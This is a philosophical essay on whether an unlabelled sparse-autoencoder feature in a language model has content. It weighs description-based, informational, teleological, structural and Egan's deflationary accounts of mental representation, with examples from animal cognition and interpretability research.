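Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone and then paws at the spot. We naturally explain this by saying he believes there is a bone in the yard. But Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein, nor could anyone explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person who knew this little about bones had beliefs about them.

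David Armstrong had suggested that the trouble is only ignorance, and that animal psychologists might one day discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs. Stich imagines that they do all the necessary research and find a list of properties of shape, chemistry and texture, P₁ to Pₙ, such that Fido treats a thing as a bone when and only when it has them all. When Fido sees such a thing, he does not believe that there is a bone in front of him, because he lacks our concept of a bone. It is even less plausible that he believes there is an object with P₁ to Pₙ in front of him, which would require knowing a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry. The psychologists know exactly what triggers Fido's response, but they still have no sentence that states his belief.

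Stich thinks we can attribute a specific content only to someone whose beliefs form a network broadly like our own. Davidson held a similar view, but he required a background of true beliefs rather than shared ones.

Davidson borrowed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up a tree. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, we could say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard. These are different beliefs, even if the furry object is the cat. We could find out which belief a person has by talking to them, but Davidson thought that nothing in the behaviour of a creature without speech could justify such fine distinctions. He also thought that a belief is about cats only if the believer has many other beliefs about them, such as that they are living things and continue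 to exist through changes. Otherwise we could not say that the belief is about a cat rather than just its surface.

We can reconstruct the argument that these cases suggest as follows:

1. If the dog's belief has determinate content, some sentence of ours states that content.
2. A sentence states the content only if its words express the dog's own way of thinking about things.
3. Our words "bone" and "tree", and any words we might use instead, express concepts that a thinker has only if she has many related beliefs.
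4. The dog lacks those beliefs.
5. So no sentence of ours states what the dog believes.
6. So the dog's belief has no determinate content.

One objection to step 3 is that it requires too much. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to Davidson that no two people share all their background beliefs, so under a strict version no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Stich requires only a large overlap in beliefs, which avoids that result but leaves no sharp line between a child and a dog. Bermúdez and others have defended another reply, which is to stipulate new meanings for our words, so that "bone" in a report about Fido implies no more than his behaviour supports.

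Step 1 matters most, because without it the argument shows only that we lack the words. The 2001 dissertation *Thoughts Animals Can Think* discusses a related worry about precision, which it calls "the specificity argument". It responds by appealing to theories on which a content need not have the form of a sentence. Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, identifies contents with sets of possible worlds.

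### What Stich and Davidson conclude

Stich endorses only part of the argument. He moves quickly from saying that a state has no content we can specify to saying that it has no content, and he sees no obvious way for such a state to be true or false. But he doubts that this would stop it from being a belief. A scientist in the distant future may hold a theory so unlike ours that we could not state it, and it would be perverse to say that she believes nothing. He adds that if beliefs had to have contents we can specify, the line between beliefs and similar states would depend on how much a creature resembles us, which would make it useless to a science of behaviour. He concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs.

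Davidson seems to go further. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which means understanding the difference between what is so and what it takes to be so. He thought a creature could acquire this concept only by comparing its responses with those of someone it talks to. Most readers take him to mean that animals do not think. But Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as a sceptic who argues only that we could never confirm that they do. She cites his remark that, without communication, nobody would know how to begin checking whether a creature has such beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson also denied relying on the principle that whatever we cannot verify does not exist.

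On Couto's reading, Davidson stops short of step 6, leaving open that there is a fact about what the dog thinks even though nobody would ever be entitled to state it. Roskies argues that the argument about the concept of belief depends on an ambiguity in what having that concept takes. If it takes little, some creatures without language have the concept, and if it takes a great deal, a creature can have beliefs without it.

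### Beck on why we cannot say what animals think

In 2013 Jacob Beck proposed a way to accept step 5 and reject step 6. He holds that animals have thoughts with definite contents, but that we cannot at present say precisely what those contents are. He calls the second claim the indeterminacy thesis, though he locates the imprecision in our sentences and not in the animals' thoughts. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, sets out the four explanations Beck considered for why our sentences fail.

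Beck argues that forty years of experiments have taught us a great deal about animal minds but have brought no real progress towards sentences that state animals' thoughts exactly. This is a reply to the objection that researchers may have had too little time to find such sentences.

We often find out what people think without asking them. To learn whether someone prefers pears to apples, we can offer her both on many occasions and see which she takes. This counts against another explanation, that animals are mute and so we cannot ask them. The problem also remains when an animal has some language. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck, 2019), a later article for general readers, discusses Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language. Researchers had wondered what she was thinking, and once she used words they had to work out what those meant.

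Beck also doubts that animal contents are hard to put into words because they are unfamiliar. A scholar who studies Aristotle's word *psyche* and a student who first hears a physicist speak of mass both face unfamiliar contents, but with enough study they come to understand them and put them into words. If unfamiliarity were the trouble with animals, study should have helped there too. Beck cites Susan Carey's evidence that people and other animals share some basic representations, for example of objects and of agents with goals, so animal contents may not be so foreign to us.

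Beck prefers the explanation that animal thoughts have a nonlinguistic format. He starts from W. V. O. Quine's work on translating an unknown language. A translator can work out what "Schnee ist weiss" means because "Schnee" appears in other sentences, which lets her match it with "snow". If the parts of an animal's thought do not correspond to words, she has nothing to match. The *Mona Lisa* is also hard to put into words. We can say that it shows a woman with a sly smile, but there are countless sly smiles and the painting shows only one.

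Beck argues that a list of the colour of every pixel in a picture is a set of instructions for copying the picture, not a translation of it. Someone could reproduce the front page of a newspaper by following a list of keys to press, but that list would be about keys, not the news. Similarly, a list of every weight that feeds into F would let us rebuild F without telling us what it represents.

The painting is a good counterexample to step 1 if its content is definite. We have reason to think it is, because we can look at a copy and see that the smile is wrong. McDowell could add that we can state this content by saying "She is smiling thus" in front of the picture. The analogy shows that content can be definite without a full verbal description. Because we cannot look at a dog's thought in this way, the analogy leaves open whether the thought has such content, and Beck relies on the evidence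 that animals think at all to argue that it does.

### Unfamiliar contents after all

Danón accepts that differences of format cause some of the trouble, but argues that other cases involve unfamiliar contents. She first questions Beck's comparison with the scholar. Following Daniel Dennett, she distinguishes expressing a thought (finding words with the same content) from describing it (explaining in our own terms how it differs from our thoughts). A scholar who understands *psyche* may have no English phrase for it and may have to rely on footnotes and long explanations, which describe the content without expressing it. Some of these translation problems have lasted far longer than forty years. Crelier (2020) uses the same distinction for the opposite purpose, to show how language could express animal thoughts.

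Danón points out that "woman" leaves out most of the detail in the *Mona Lisa* but applies without distortion, because the painting does represent a woman. We often cannot find similarly broad words for animal thoughts, so format cannot be the whole problem. For example, when several female vervet monkeys were sitting together with their young out of sight, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played the cry of one of the young through a hidden loudspeaker. Its mother tended to look towards the sound or approach it, while the other females tended to look at her. The others evidently connect her with that infant, but "mother" implies facts about birth and descent that the monkeys may not know. The word "relative" is broader but still implies a blood tie.

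Danón concludes that we need both explanations, and that each predicts a different kind of mistake. If an animal's thought differs from ours in format, our sentence about it may have the right subject matter but mislead us about what else the animal can think. When we say that one chimpanzee thinks another is its superior, we tend to assume it could also think that the other is not its superior, but a picture-like format may have no way to represent "not". If the thought differs in content, our sentence uses the wrong words, as "relative" seems to be for the monkeys.

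The explanations rank differently for F. Researchers have studied animals for decades, but people in the story have tried only hundreds of sentences with F, and a computer could test it on millions, so too little time is a serious possibility. The network is not mute, since it produces fluent English, but we would have to check any account of F it produced against F's activations, much as researchers had to work out what Sarah's words meant. "Comma" seems to fit F as "woman" fits the painting, since it is true of everything F responds to and leaves out only detail. That would favour format over unfamiliar content if we could see the missing detail, as we can in the painting. With F, we know only that some detail is missing, because the activations differ.

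### Concepts defined by descriptions

Interpretability research has a working rule that resembles step 1. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and in practice they identify each concept by a natural-language description. They call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. So a feature that matches no description is not interpretable.

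The rule allows many kinds of concept, with descriptions such as "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "Something that ends in 'it'". But it excludes any concept that cannot be described. Peng and colleagues do recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering "unknown concepts", but they mean concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance as the answer to her question. For example, someone might know what surprise is but learn from an autoencoder that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

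This is a reasonable rule for choosing useful features, since a researcher who wants a hypothesis about headlines needs one she can write down. Peng and colleagues do not claim that other features represent nothing. Someone who concluded from a low score that a feature represents nothing would need step 1 as a premise, and would face Stich's complaint about drawing distinctions by resemblance to us. A feature could become interpretable because the labeler learned a new word, even though nothing in the network had changed.

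### What the view says of F

If content needs a concept to state it, then F as it stands has no determinate content. F separates some commas from others and improves the model's predictions, but on this view none of its activations is right or wrong about anything, including the 3.1 at "No, the train has already left".

On Stich's standard, a successful rule might not change this. Suppose someone writes two pages that predict F's activation at every comma, in terms of subordinate clauses and word frequencies. A labeler would consider the problem solved. But like the list P₁ to Pₙ for Fido's response to bones, the rule would state exactly what triggers F in concepts that the network may not have, so it would not be a faithful statement of what F represents.

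Suppose someone finds a short description instead, in concepts the network seems to share. A defender of the view could say that F acquired its content on the day of the discovery, but that is hard to believe, because the network did not change that day. If she says instead that F had the content all along, then step 1 has to allow for sentences we have not yet thought of, and the hundreds of failed guesses about F do not show that it lacks determinate content.

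## The case that function, information or structure fixes content

If F had a content before anyone found words for it, something other than our words must have given it that content. Naturalists look for the source of content in facts about the system and its world, such as what causes a state, what the state is for and how it relates to the system's other states. On this view, a labeler's vocabulary limits what the labeler can report but does not affect what F represents. Naturalists disagree about which facts matter, and their theories often assign different contents to the same state.

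### Information and the problem of error

On the simplest informational theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and she has made no mistake. The same would be true of anything else that caused the state. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

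Dretske proposed a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

R indicates C only if C is certain to hold whenever R occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. It would stop indicating this if squirrels began to ring them too. Indication therefore cannot be mistaken, because if R ever occurs without C, R does not indicate C.

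A looser relation, such as correlation, allows exceptions but does not single out one content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small piece of texture, so if correlation were enough to fix content, the cell would represent all three. The paper also describes someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone's, so the amount of information cannot explain her mistake.

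Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can make you think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing that thought, painted mules would stop causing it too, but zebras would still cause it if painted mules stopped. The thought is therefore about zebras, and applying it to the mule is an error.

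### What selection adds

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Teleological theories define functions by this kind of history, so a heart's function is to pump even if it is too damaged to do so. Dretske applied this idea to information. On his account, a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited the state to indicate that condition. If the state later occurs without the condition, it has failed to perform its function and is in error.

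Dretske saw a difficulty in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. When this happens, the magnets are in error if their function is to indicate sediment without oxygen, but they are working correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

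Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander look for what fixes content in different parts of the mechanism. The producer is the system that makes a representation, and the consumer is the system that uses it. A beaver that splashes its tail to warn of danger is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly treats a monkey's call as true if the circumstances would make the hearers' response appropriate. Inside one animal, the producer and the consumer might be two parts of the nervous system.

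Millikan holds that a state's consumer, the system that uses the state, fixes its content. The content is whatever the state had to correspond to in order to help such consumers survive in the past. This correspondence need not have been reliable, as long as it held often enough for the consumers to benefit.

Neander holds that the producer of a perceptual state fixes its content. The state represents the feature that natural selection shaped the producer to respond to. Several links in a causal chain may fit this description, such as a dark object and the light it reflects. Neander chooses the object because the eye responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round.

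Neander's and Millikan's theories can assign very different contents to the same state, as Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu shows. These imaginary creatures were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped them avoid snorf. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, it represents that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

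### Flies, food and small dark moving things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in its pond is usually a fly. A visual state triggers this response, and philosophers have long argued about what that state represents.

Fodor argued that teleological theories cannot determine what a frog's perceptual state represents. If all the small, dark, moving things in the pond are flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have fed the frog equally well, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. A theorist may describe the function either way, but if the content depends on which description she chooses, it is not a fact about the frog.

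The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. This reply rules out some rival contents, but in the frog's case at least two features of the prey contributed to selection. The frog detected its prey because the prey was small, dark and moving, and the prey kept the frog alive because it was nutritious.

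On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog only when there was food in front of it. On Neander's, it represents a small, dark, moving thing, because the frog's eye cannot detect nutrition and natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. Nicholas Agar includes every property that played a causal role, so on his theory the state represents small, dark, moving food. The table shows whether each proposal would count the state as accurate for three invented causes.

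| Proposed content | A dark pellet rolling past | A small dark beetle, good to eat | A pale grub lying still, good to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Error | Error | Error |
| Frog food (Millikan) | Error | Accurate | Accurate |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Accurate | Accurate | Error |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Error | Accurate | Error |

Under Neander's proposal, real frogs can still make mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

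Critics object that Millikan's theory implies much narrower content than she claims. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one with a crow standing nearby, so on her theory the state seems to represent uninfected food with no crow in the area. Neander's theory avoids this problem because the frog's eye does not respond to infections. It also fits the science of vision, in which the brain represents visible surfaces before anything hidden behind them. But it is hard to extend beyond perception because, as Millikan points out, tomorrow does not cause our thoughts about tomorrow.

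### Position among other states

Structural theories explain a state's content by its relations to the system's other states. In Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, which he developed in the 1980s, the content of a network's state depends on its position relative to the other states in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The state for orange, for example, lies between the states for red and yellow.

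Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that we learn nothing from these positions until we know what the dimensions stand for. Two people's states for orange have the same position only if their spaces have the same dimensions, but no two brains have the same neurons. If we match the dimensions by what they represent, for example by finding one in each brain that stands for redness, we assume the kind of content that the theory should explain.

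Churchland replied in 1998 with a method from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that compares whole spaces without matching their dimensions. We measure the distance between every pair of states in one network, do the same in the other, and check whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together. Suppose a network with three neurons puts red and orange 1 unit apart, orange and blue 5 apart, and red and blue 6 apart. In a network with five neurons, the corresponding distances are 2, 10 and 12. Each distance is doubled, so the spaces have the same shape even though they differ in dimension. Laakso and Cottrell found very similar shapes in networks they had trained to sort colours using different kinds of input.

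Neuroscientists now compare brains in much the same way. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes an experiment by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who recorded how the brains of people and macaques responded to a varied set of pictures. In both species, the responses to living things clustered apart from the responses to other objects, with smaller clusters inside, such as those for faces and body parts. Poldrack warns that there is no single correct similarity space, because equally legitimate methods of analysis give different ones.

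This answers the objection about dimensions but does not establish what the states represent. Distances of 1, 5 and 6 also fit three towns on a straight road, or three dates. Goldstein and Levinstein note that several sets of physical properties can share one structure, so structure alone does not determine which of them a state refers to. They report an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples that named the direction of the 1. After examples of some directions, the model could name the others, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the model had a stable structure of directions. But that structure fitted both the original and the rotated layout, and the researchers' examples determined which one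 applied.

Comparing whole spaces also relies on outside information, since we pair the states in the two networks by the colours or pictures that caused them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large AI models are converging on the structure of one underlying reality. Its main evidence is that the patterns of similarity between inputs match more closely across models as the models get larger. Landau and Keren reply that even if models organise their inputs alike, we may not know what any of their states represent. They add that chance matches become more common as models grow, and that many of the reported effects disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this.

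A structural theorist can respond that causes fix the contents of a few states and structure fixes the rest, much as knowing the names of two towns on a map helps us identify the others. The theory is then partly informational, and it needs its own account of how those few states can be in error.

### Whether training counts as selection

Teleological theories do not all require biological evolution. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also allows functions to come from learning with feedback, from helping an organism to persist and from deliberate design. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can serve as selection for a language model. Training adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce its prediction error, and weights that reduce the error tend to remain, as useful traits do in a population. Unlike mutations, these adjustments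 are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think the difference is irrelevant because both processes give us a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

Shea explains why he requires a history by imagining two machines that come into being by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably lets them glance off its hand. If success were whatever a machine reliably does, Misser would fail whenever it happened to catch something. Shea concludes that such a machine has no successes or failures until learning, or some other benefit, has favoured one result. Training gives a language model this kind of history by favouring the correct next word.

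Training shaped the network's weights, but the autoencoder that found F came later. F has a function only if the network came to use this direction because doing so reduced its errors. Deleting F makes the model's predictions worse, so F helps now. To find out whether it helped earlier in training, we could repeat the deletion on copies of the network saved at different stages.

Consumers are easier to find, because a network's later layers use what its earlier layers produce, and Millikan does not seem to require that a consumer be able to think. Landau and Keren therefore hold that finding out what a state represents requires tracing the components that use it.

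### Information and use in interpretability methods

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principles that theorists use to assign content. Information principles appeal to a state's causes, and use principles appeal to its effects. Interpretability methods rely on one or both.

To test what information a network's activations carry, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the input from those activations. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Their probes then classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have computed the board from them. But the researchers also tested how the network used the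 activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Chalmers classifies causal tracing as relying almost entirely on use. Researchers corrupt a network's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer outputs "Paris" as the tower's location. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations bring back "Paris".

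Sparse autoencoder research relies on information when a labeler reads the texts that activate a feature, and on use when researchers amplify or delete the feature. Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations tests only information, so a label could get a perfect score and still be wrong about what the feature does for the network. Chalmers notes that information works better for perception than for abstract concepts and that use often leaves several contents possible, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

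### Contents for F

Under Dretske's condition, F's activation indicates everything that always holds when F is active. It indicates that there is a comma, that there is a punctuation mark, and that the words before the comma belong to the set of contexts that activate F. The last is the most specific, but F could never misrepresent it. F therefore has many contents and makes no errors on this theory, and its activation of 3.1 at "No, the train has already left" is as accurate as its activation of 8.2 after "lunch". On Fodor's theory, the 3.1 would be an error if F responded to "No" only because it responded to the other contexts. We could test this only by stopping F from responding to one and checking whether it still responded to the other.

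On Neander's approach, F represents the property of contexts that training shaped it to respond to. An activation that training merely failed to remove would be an error. If deleting F only at commas after "No" improved the predictions there, this would suggest that F's response to "No" is a by-product, like the thump of the heart. We could begin to fill in C, the set of contexts in which a comma should activate F, by repeating the test on thousands of kinds of context.

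On Millikan's approach, F's content is that the next word belongs to a certain set, W. The later layers use F to make the words in W more likely, which reduces the error only if one of them does come next. If F activates after "After lunch" and makes "we" more likely, that activation is accurate in "After lunch, we walked to the harbour". It would be inaccurate if the sentence continued with a word outside W, even though F had responded as usual. We could find W by amplifying F and recording which words become more likely, and W might be easier to describe than C. But F's effects may depend on what else is active, in which case W would change from one sentence to the next.

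A structural theory fixes F's content by its relations to other features. If F's direction lay between a direction for commas in lists and one for commas after opening phrases, F would represent whatever kind of comma lies between those two. The theory requires that the neighbouring features already have contents, and that F keeps the same neighbours when researchers train another autoencoder. It also does not settle which of F's activations are errors, because the position of F's direction does not determine when F should be active.

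Only the teleological theories, then, give F a standard of error that we could test, and even they have trouble with new contexts. Two properties might occur together at every comma in the training text, but a new text might contain a comma with only one of them. Shea has an answer for codes that follow a simple rule. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar by its own direction, so a dance in a new direction still has a definite content. Nobody has found such a rule for F. Shea also expects nonconceptual representations to have less determinate contents than concepts, because they have a narrower range of uses, and F has only one known use.

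### Fixing a content and expressing it

A critic may object that the naturalist still has to state these contents in words. Millikan can say "frog food" and Neander can say "small, dark, moving thing", but neither has a phrase for what F represents. The critic might conclude that if nobody can state F's content, we have no reason to believe it has any.

The reply depends on distinguishing what fixes a content from what expresses it. In Chalmers's example, the semantics of "+" is that it means addition, and the metasemantics might be that it means this because of how people use it. A theorist could have the metasemantics of F without the semantics. She could say that F represents the condition that had to hold for its effects to reduce error in training, but have no phrase that expresses this condition. In the same way, "the disease that killed the patient in bed four" can pick out a disease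 that no doctor has identified. The theorist's description of what F represents is more informative than "whatever this direction responds to", because it allows for F to respond wrongly.

The naturalist therefore rejects the premise that a state has determinate content only if one of our sentences states it. If Millikan or Neander is right, the visual states of frogs had contents before people existed to describe them. The naturalist can also answer Stich's example of Fido, because teleological theories generally concern what a state refers to, not how its bearer thinks of it. So the psychologists' list of properties, P₁ to Pₙ, could correctly state what Fido's state refers to even though Fido knows no chemistry. By the same standard, a two-page rule could state F's content in concepts that the network lacks, provided it excluded the activations that were errors.

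Vocabulary still limits what researchers can discover. When several properties of a stimulus occur together, neuroscientists can use a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to a neuron's activity. Poldrack notes that such a model tests only the properties the researcher includes. A researcher with no concept of what F represents could not knowingly include it, although she might include another property that happens to coincide with it.

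Millikan and Neander agree about what frogs detect and eat but assign different contents, and Neander defends her choice partly on the ground that it is useful to the science of vision. If the choice between theories depends on what we want to explain, content may depend on us after all. Frances Egan, who regards content as a gloss on a computation, argues that Shea's theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, and Shea has replied to her. A naturalist could say that "content" covers more than one relation between a state and the world, and that each relation holds regardless of our interests. F could then have one content as a response to the words before the comma and another as a forecast of the word after it, and neither would depend on the labeler's concepts.

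## The case that labels are only a gloss on a computation

Even a naturalist who gives F two contents thinks both are facts about the network. Frances Egan leaves the choice between such contents to the theorist. She thinks scientists of the mind can describe exactly what a state does without saying what it represents. On her view, talk of edges, flies or commas is a gloss, an informal description that connects the science to whatever we wanted to explain. If she is right, an unlabelled feature lacks a gloss but could still have a complete scientific description.

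### Finding edges without mentioning them

Egan often uses Marr's theory of early vision as an example. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) asked how a visual system could find the places where the brightness of an image changes. Their method first blurs the image to remove changes that are too fine for the chosen scale. The blur replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it, using weights that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of width σ. The method then takes the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope of the brightness is changing. Where the brightness rises most steeply, the slope stops growing and begins to shrink, so the second derivative passes through zero, and the system marks this zero-crossing.

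An invented row of eight points shows the steps. Blurring replaces each point's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The second difference, which stands in for the second derivative, is the sum of the two neighbouring values minus twice the point's own value. The end values repeat beyond the row.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
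| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After blurring | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. For a whole image, a single filter can do the blurring and the differentiating together:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) [1 − r²/(2σ²)] exp(−r²/(2σ²))

Here G is the Gaussian, r is the distance from the centre of the filter, and ∇², the Laplacian, adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. The system applies the filter at every point, marks where the result changes sign, and repeats this with other values of σ to detect changes at other scales.

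The formula has no term for edges. The sign change in the table could come from the side of a box, a shadow or a stripe of paint. The same calculation on a morning's temperatures would mark when the warming began to slow. *Zero Crossing Detector*, a reference page on image processing, notes that zero-crossings also occur in places hard to associate with any edge.

### The theory and the gloss

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, calls a description like Marr's "function-theoretic" because it specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. The mechanism's inputs and outputs have "mathematical content", meaning they stand for the numbers the function takes and returns. She calls everyday content, such as "edge", "cognitive content" and leaves it out of the theory.

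The theory includes the function, the steps that compute it, the physical structures that carry out those steps, and general facts about the environment. One such fact is that sharp changes in brightness at several scales at once usually mark a physical boundary. Together, these parts explain why computing the function helps an animal to see what is around it. Saying that zero-crossings represent edges explains nothing more, but it reminds us that the theory was meant to explain seeing.

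Egan supports this with an imagined mechanism, Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate's states vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author coins "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows. The word is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn how the mechanism helps them see. Egan concludes that theorists choose such contents to suit an audience and its questions.

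In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan applies the same reasoning to the frog. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits an explanation of how its eyes work. Millikan and Neander would then be answering different questions. Egan also goes further than McDowell, who holds that subpersonal states have only "as if" content. She thinks practical purposes shape every attribution of content, including when we attribute it to each other's beliefs.

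### Addition on a clock

Some small neural networks that do modular addition have features that match no everyday concept but have an exact mathematical description. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The network turned each number into sines and cosines, the coordinates of a point on a circle.

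We can follow the method with a modulus of 12. Let each step of 1 be a turn of 30 degrees, so that 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 210° are −0.87 and −0.5. The usual rules for adding angles give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(270° + 210°) = (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × −0.5) = −0.5

sin(270° + 210°) = (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × −0.5) = 0.87

The point with these coordinates is at 120°, which is four steps of 30°, so the answer is 4. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one.

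On one circle, the wrong answers 3 and 5 score almost as well as 4. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own frequency, which is the angle covered by a step of 1. The table adds a second circle with steps of 150 degrees.

| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
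| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The feature that gives the cosine on the second circle, cos(150° × n), is highest for 0, followed by 5 and 7. A labeler who saw only those numbers would probably find nothing they have in common. Yet the expression gives the feature's value for every input, and the rules for adding angles show what that value contributes to the answer. Everyday vocabulary has no word for this feature, but human language can still describe it, since anyone who knows trigonometry can state the expression.

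Williams and colleagues point out that a model's success at a task does not show which of many possible procedures it uses. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition average the points representing the two numbers instead of adding the points' angles.

Researchers have since found related structures in larger models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line that represents overall size. The models add two numbers by combining their helices. That year, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum and the other computes its last digit, partly with features that have plain labels, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number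 ending in 9".

Arithmetic is a favourable case because researchers know in advance which function the whole system should compute, whereas they know only that F improves some predictions.

### Computation without nameable features

There is good evidence that language models represent many things as directions, but that doesn't mean everything they do takes this form. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has an exact role in the calculation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who collected the inputs on which the counter was highest would learn little about it. A network might have similar features, which we could understand only as parts of a procedure.

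Other abilities may have no feature at all. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a long search, without any internal state that represents why the move is better. Likewise, a network might move knights correctly because many small circuits together produce the correct moves, although no feature represents the rule.

Even a good label can leave most of the computation unexplained. If a model has a feature for Arabic text, we still need to know how the model recognises Arabic. It might check only for Arabic letters, or it might also use grammar, which would take a much more complicated computation.

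A longer list of features can be a worse description. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, and its list of features would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately.

These points count against explaining a network by listing labelled features, but not against Egan, who does not require each part of a computation to have its own meaning. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan 2017) describes a model of how the brain keeps the eyes still by adding up signals about their movements. Only the state of the whole network represents the position of the eyes, not any cell or group of cells within it. The mathematical description of the network as computing an integral also applies to the network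 as a whole.

### Success and error in the world

Egan accepts that a mathematical function alone cannot explain why an animal succeeds or fails, so her theories also include facts about the environment. Marr's filter, for example, gives the same output for the same pattern of light, whether a wall or a shadow produced it. In Shimon Ullman's theory of how we see the shape of a moving object, the visual system takes three views of four points and computes the only rigid shape that fits them. This works because most objects in our world keep their shape as they move, and for Egan that fact and the function together explain the success.

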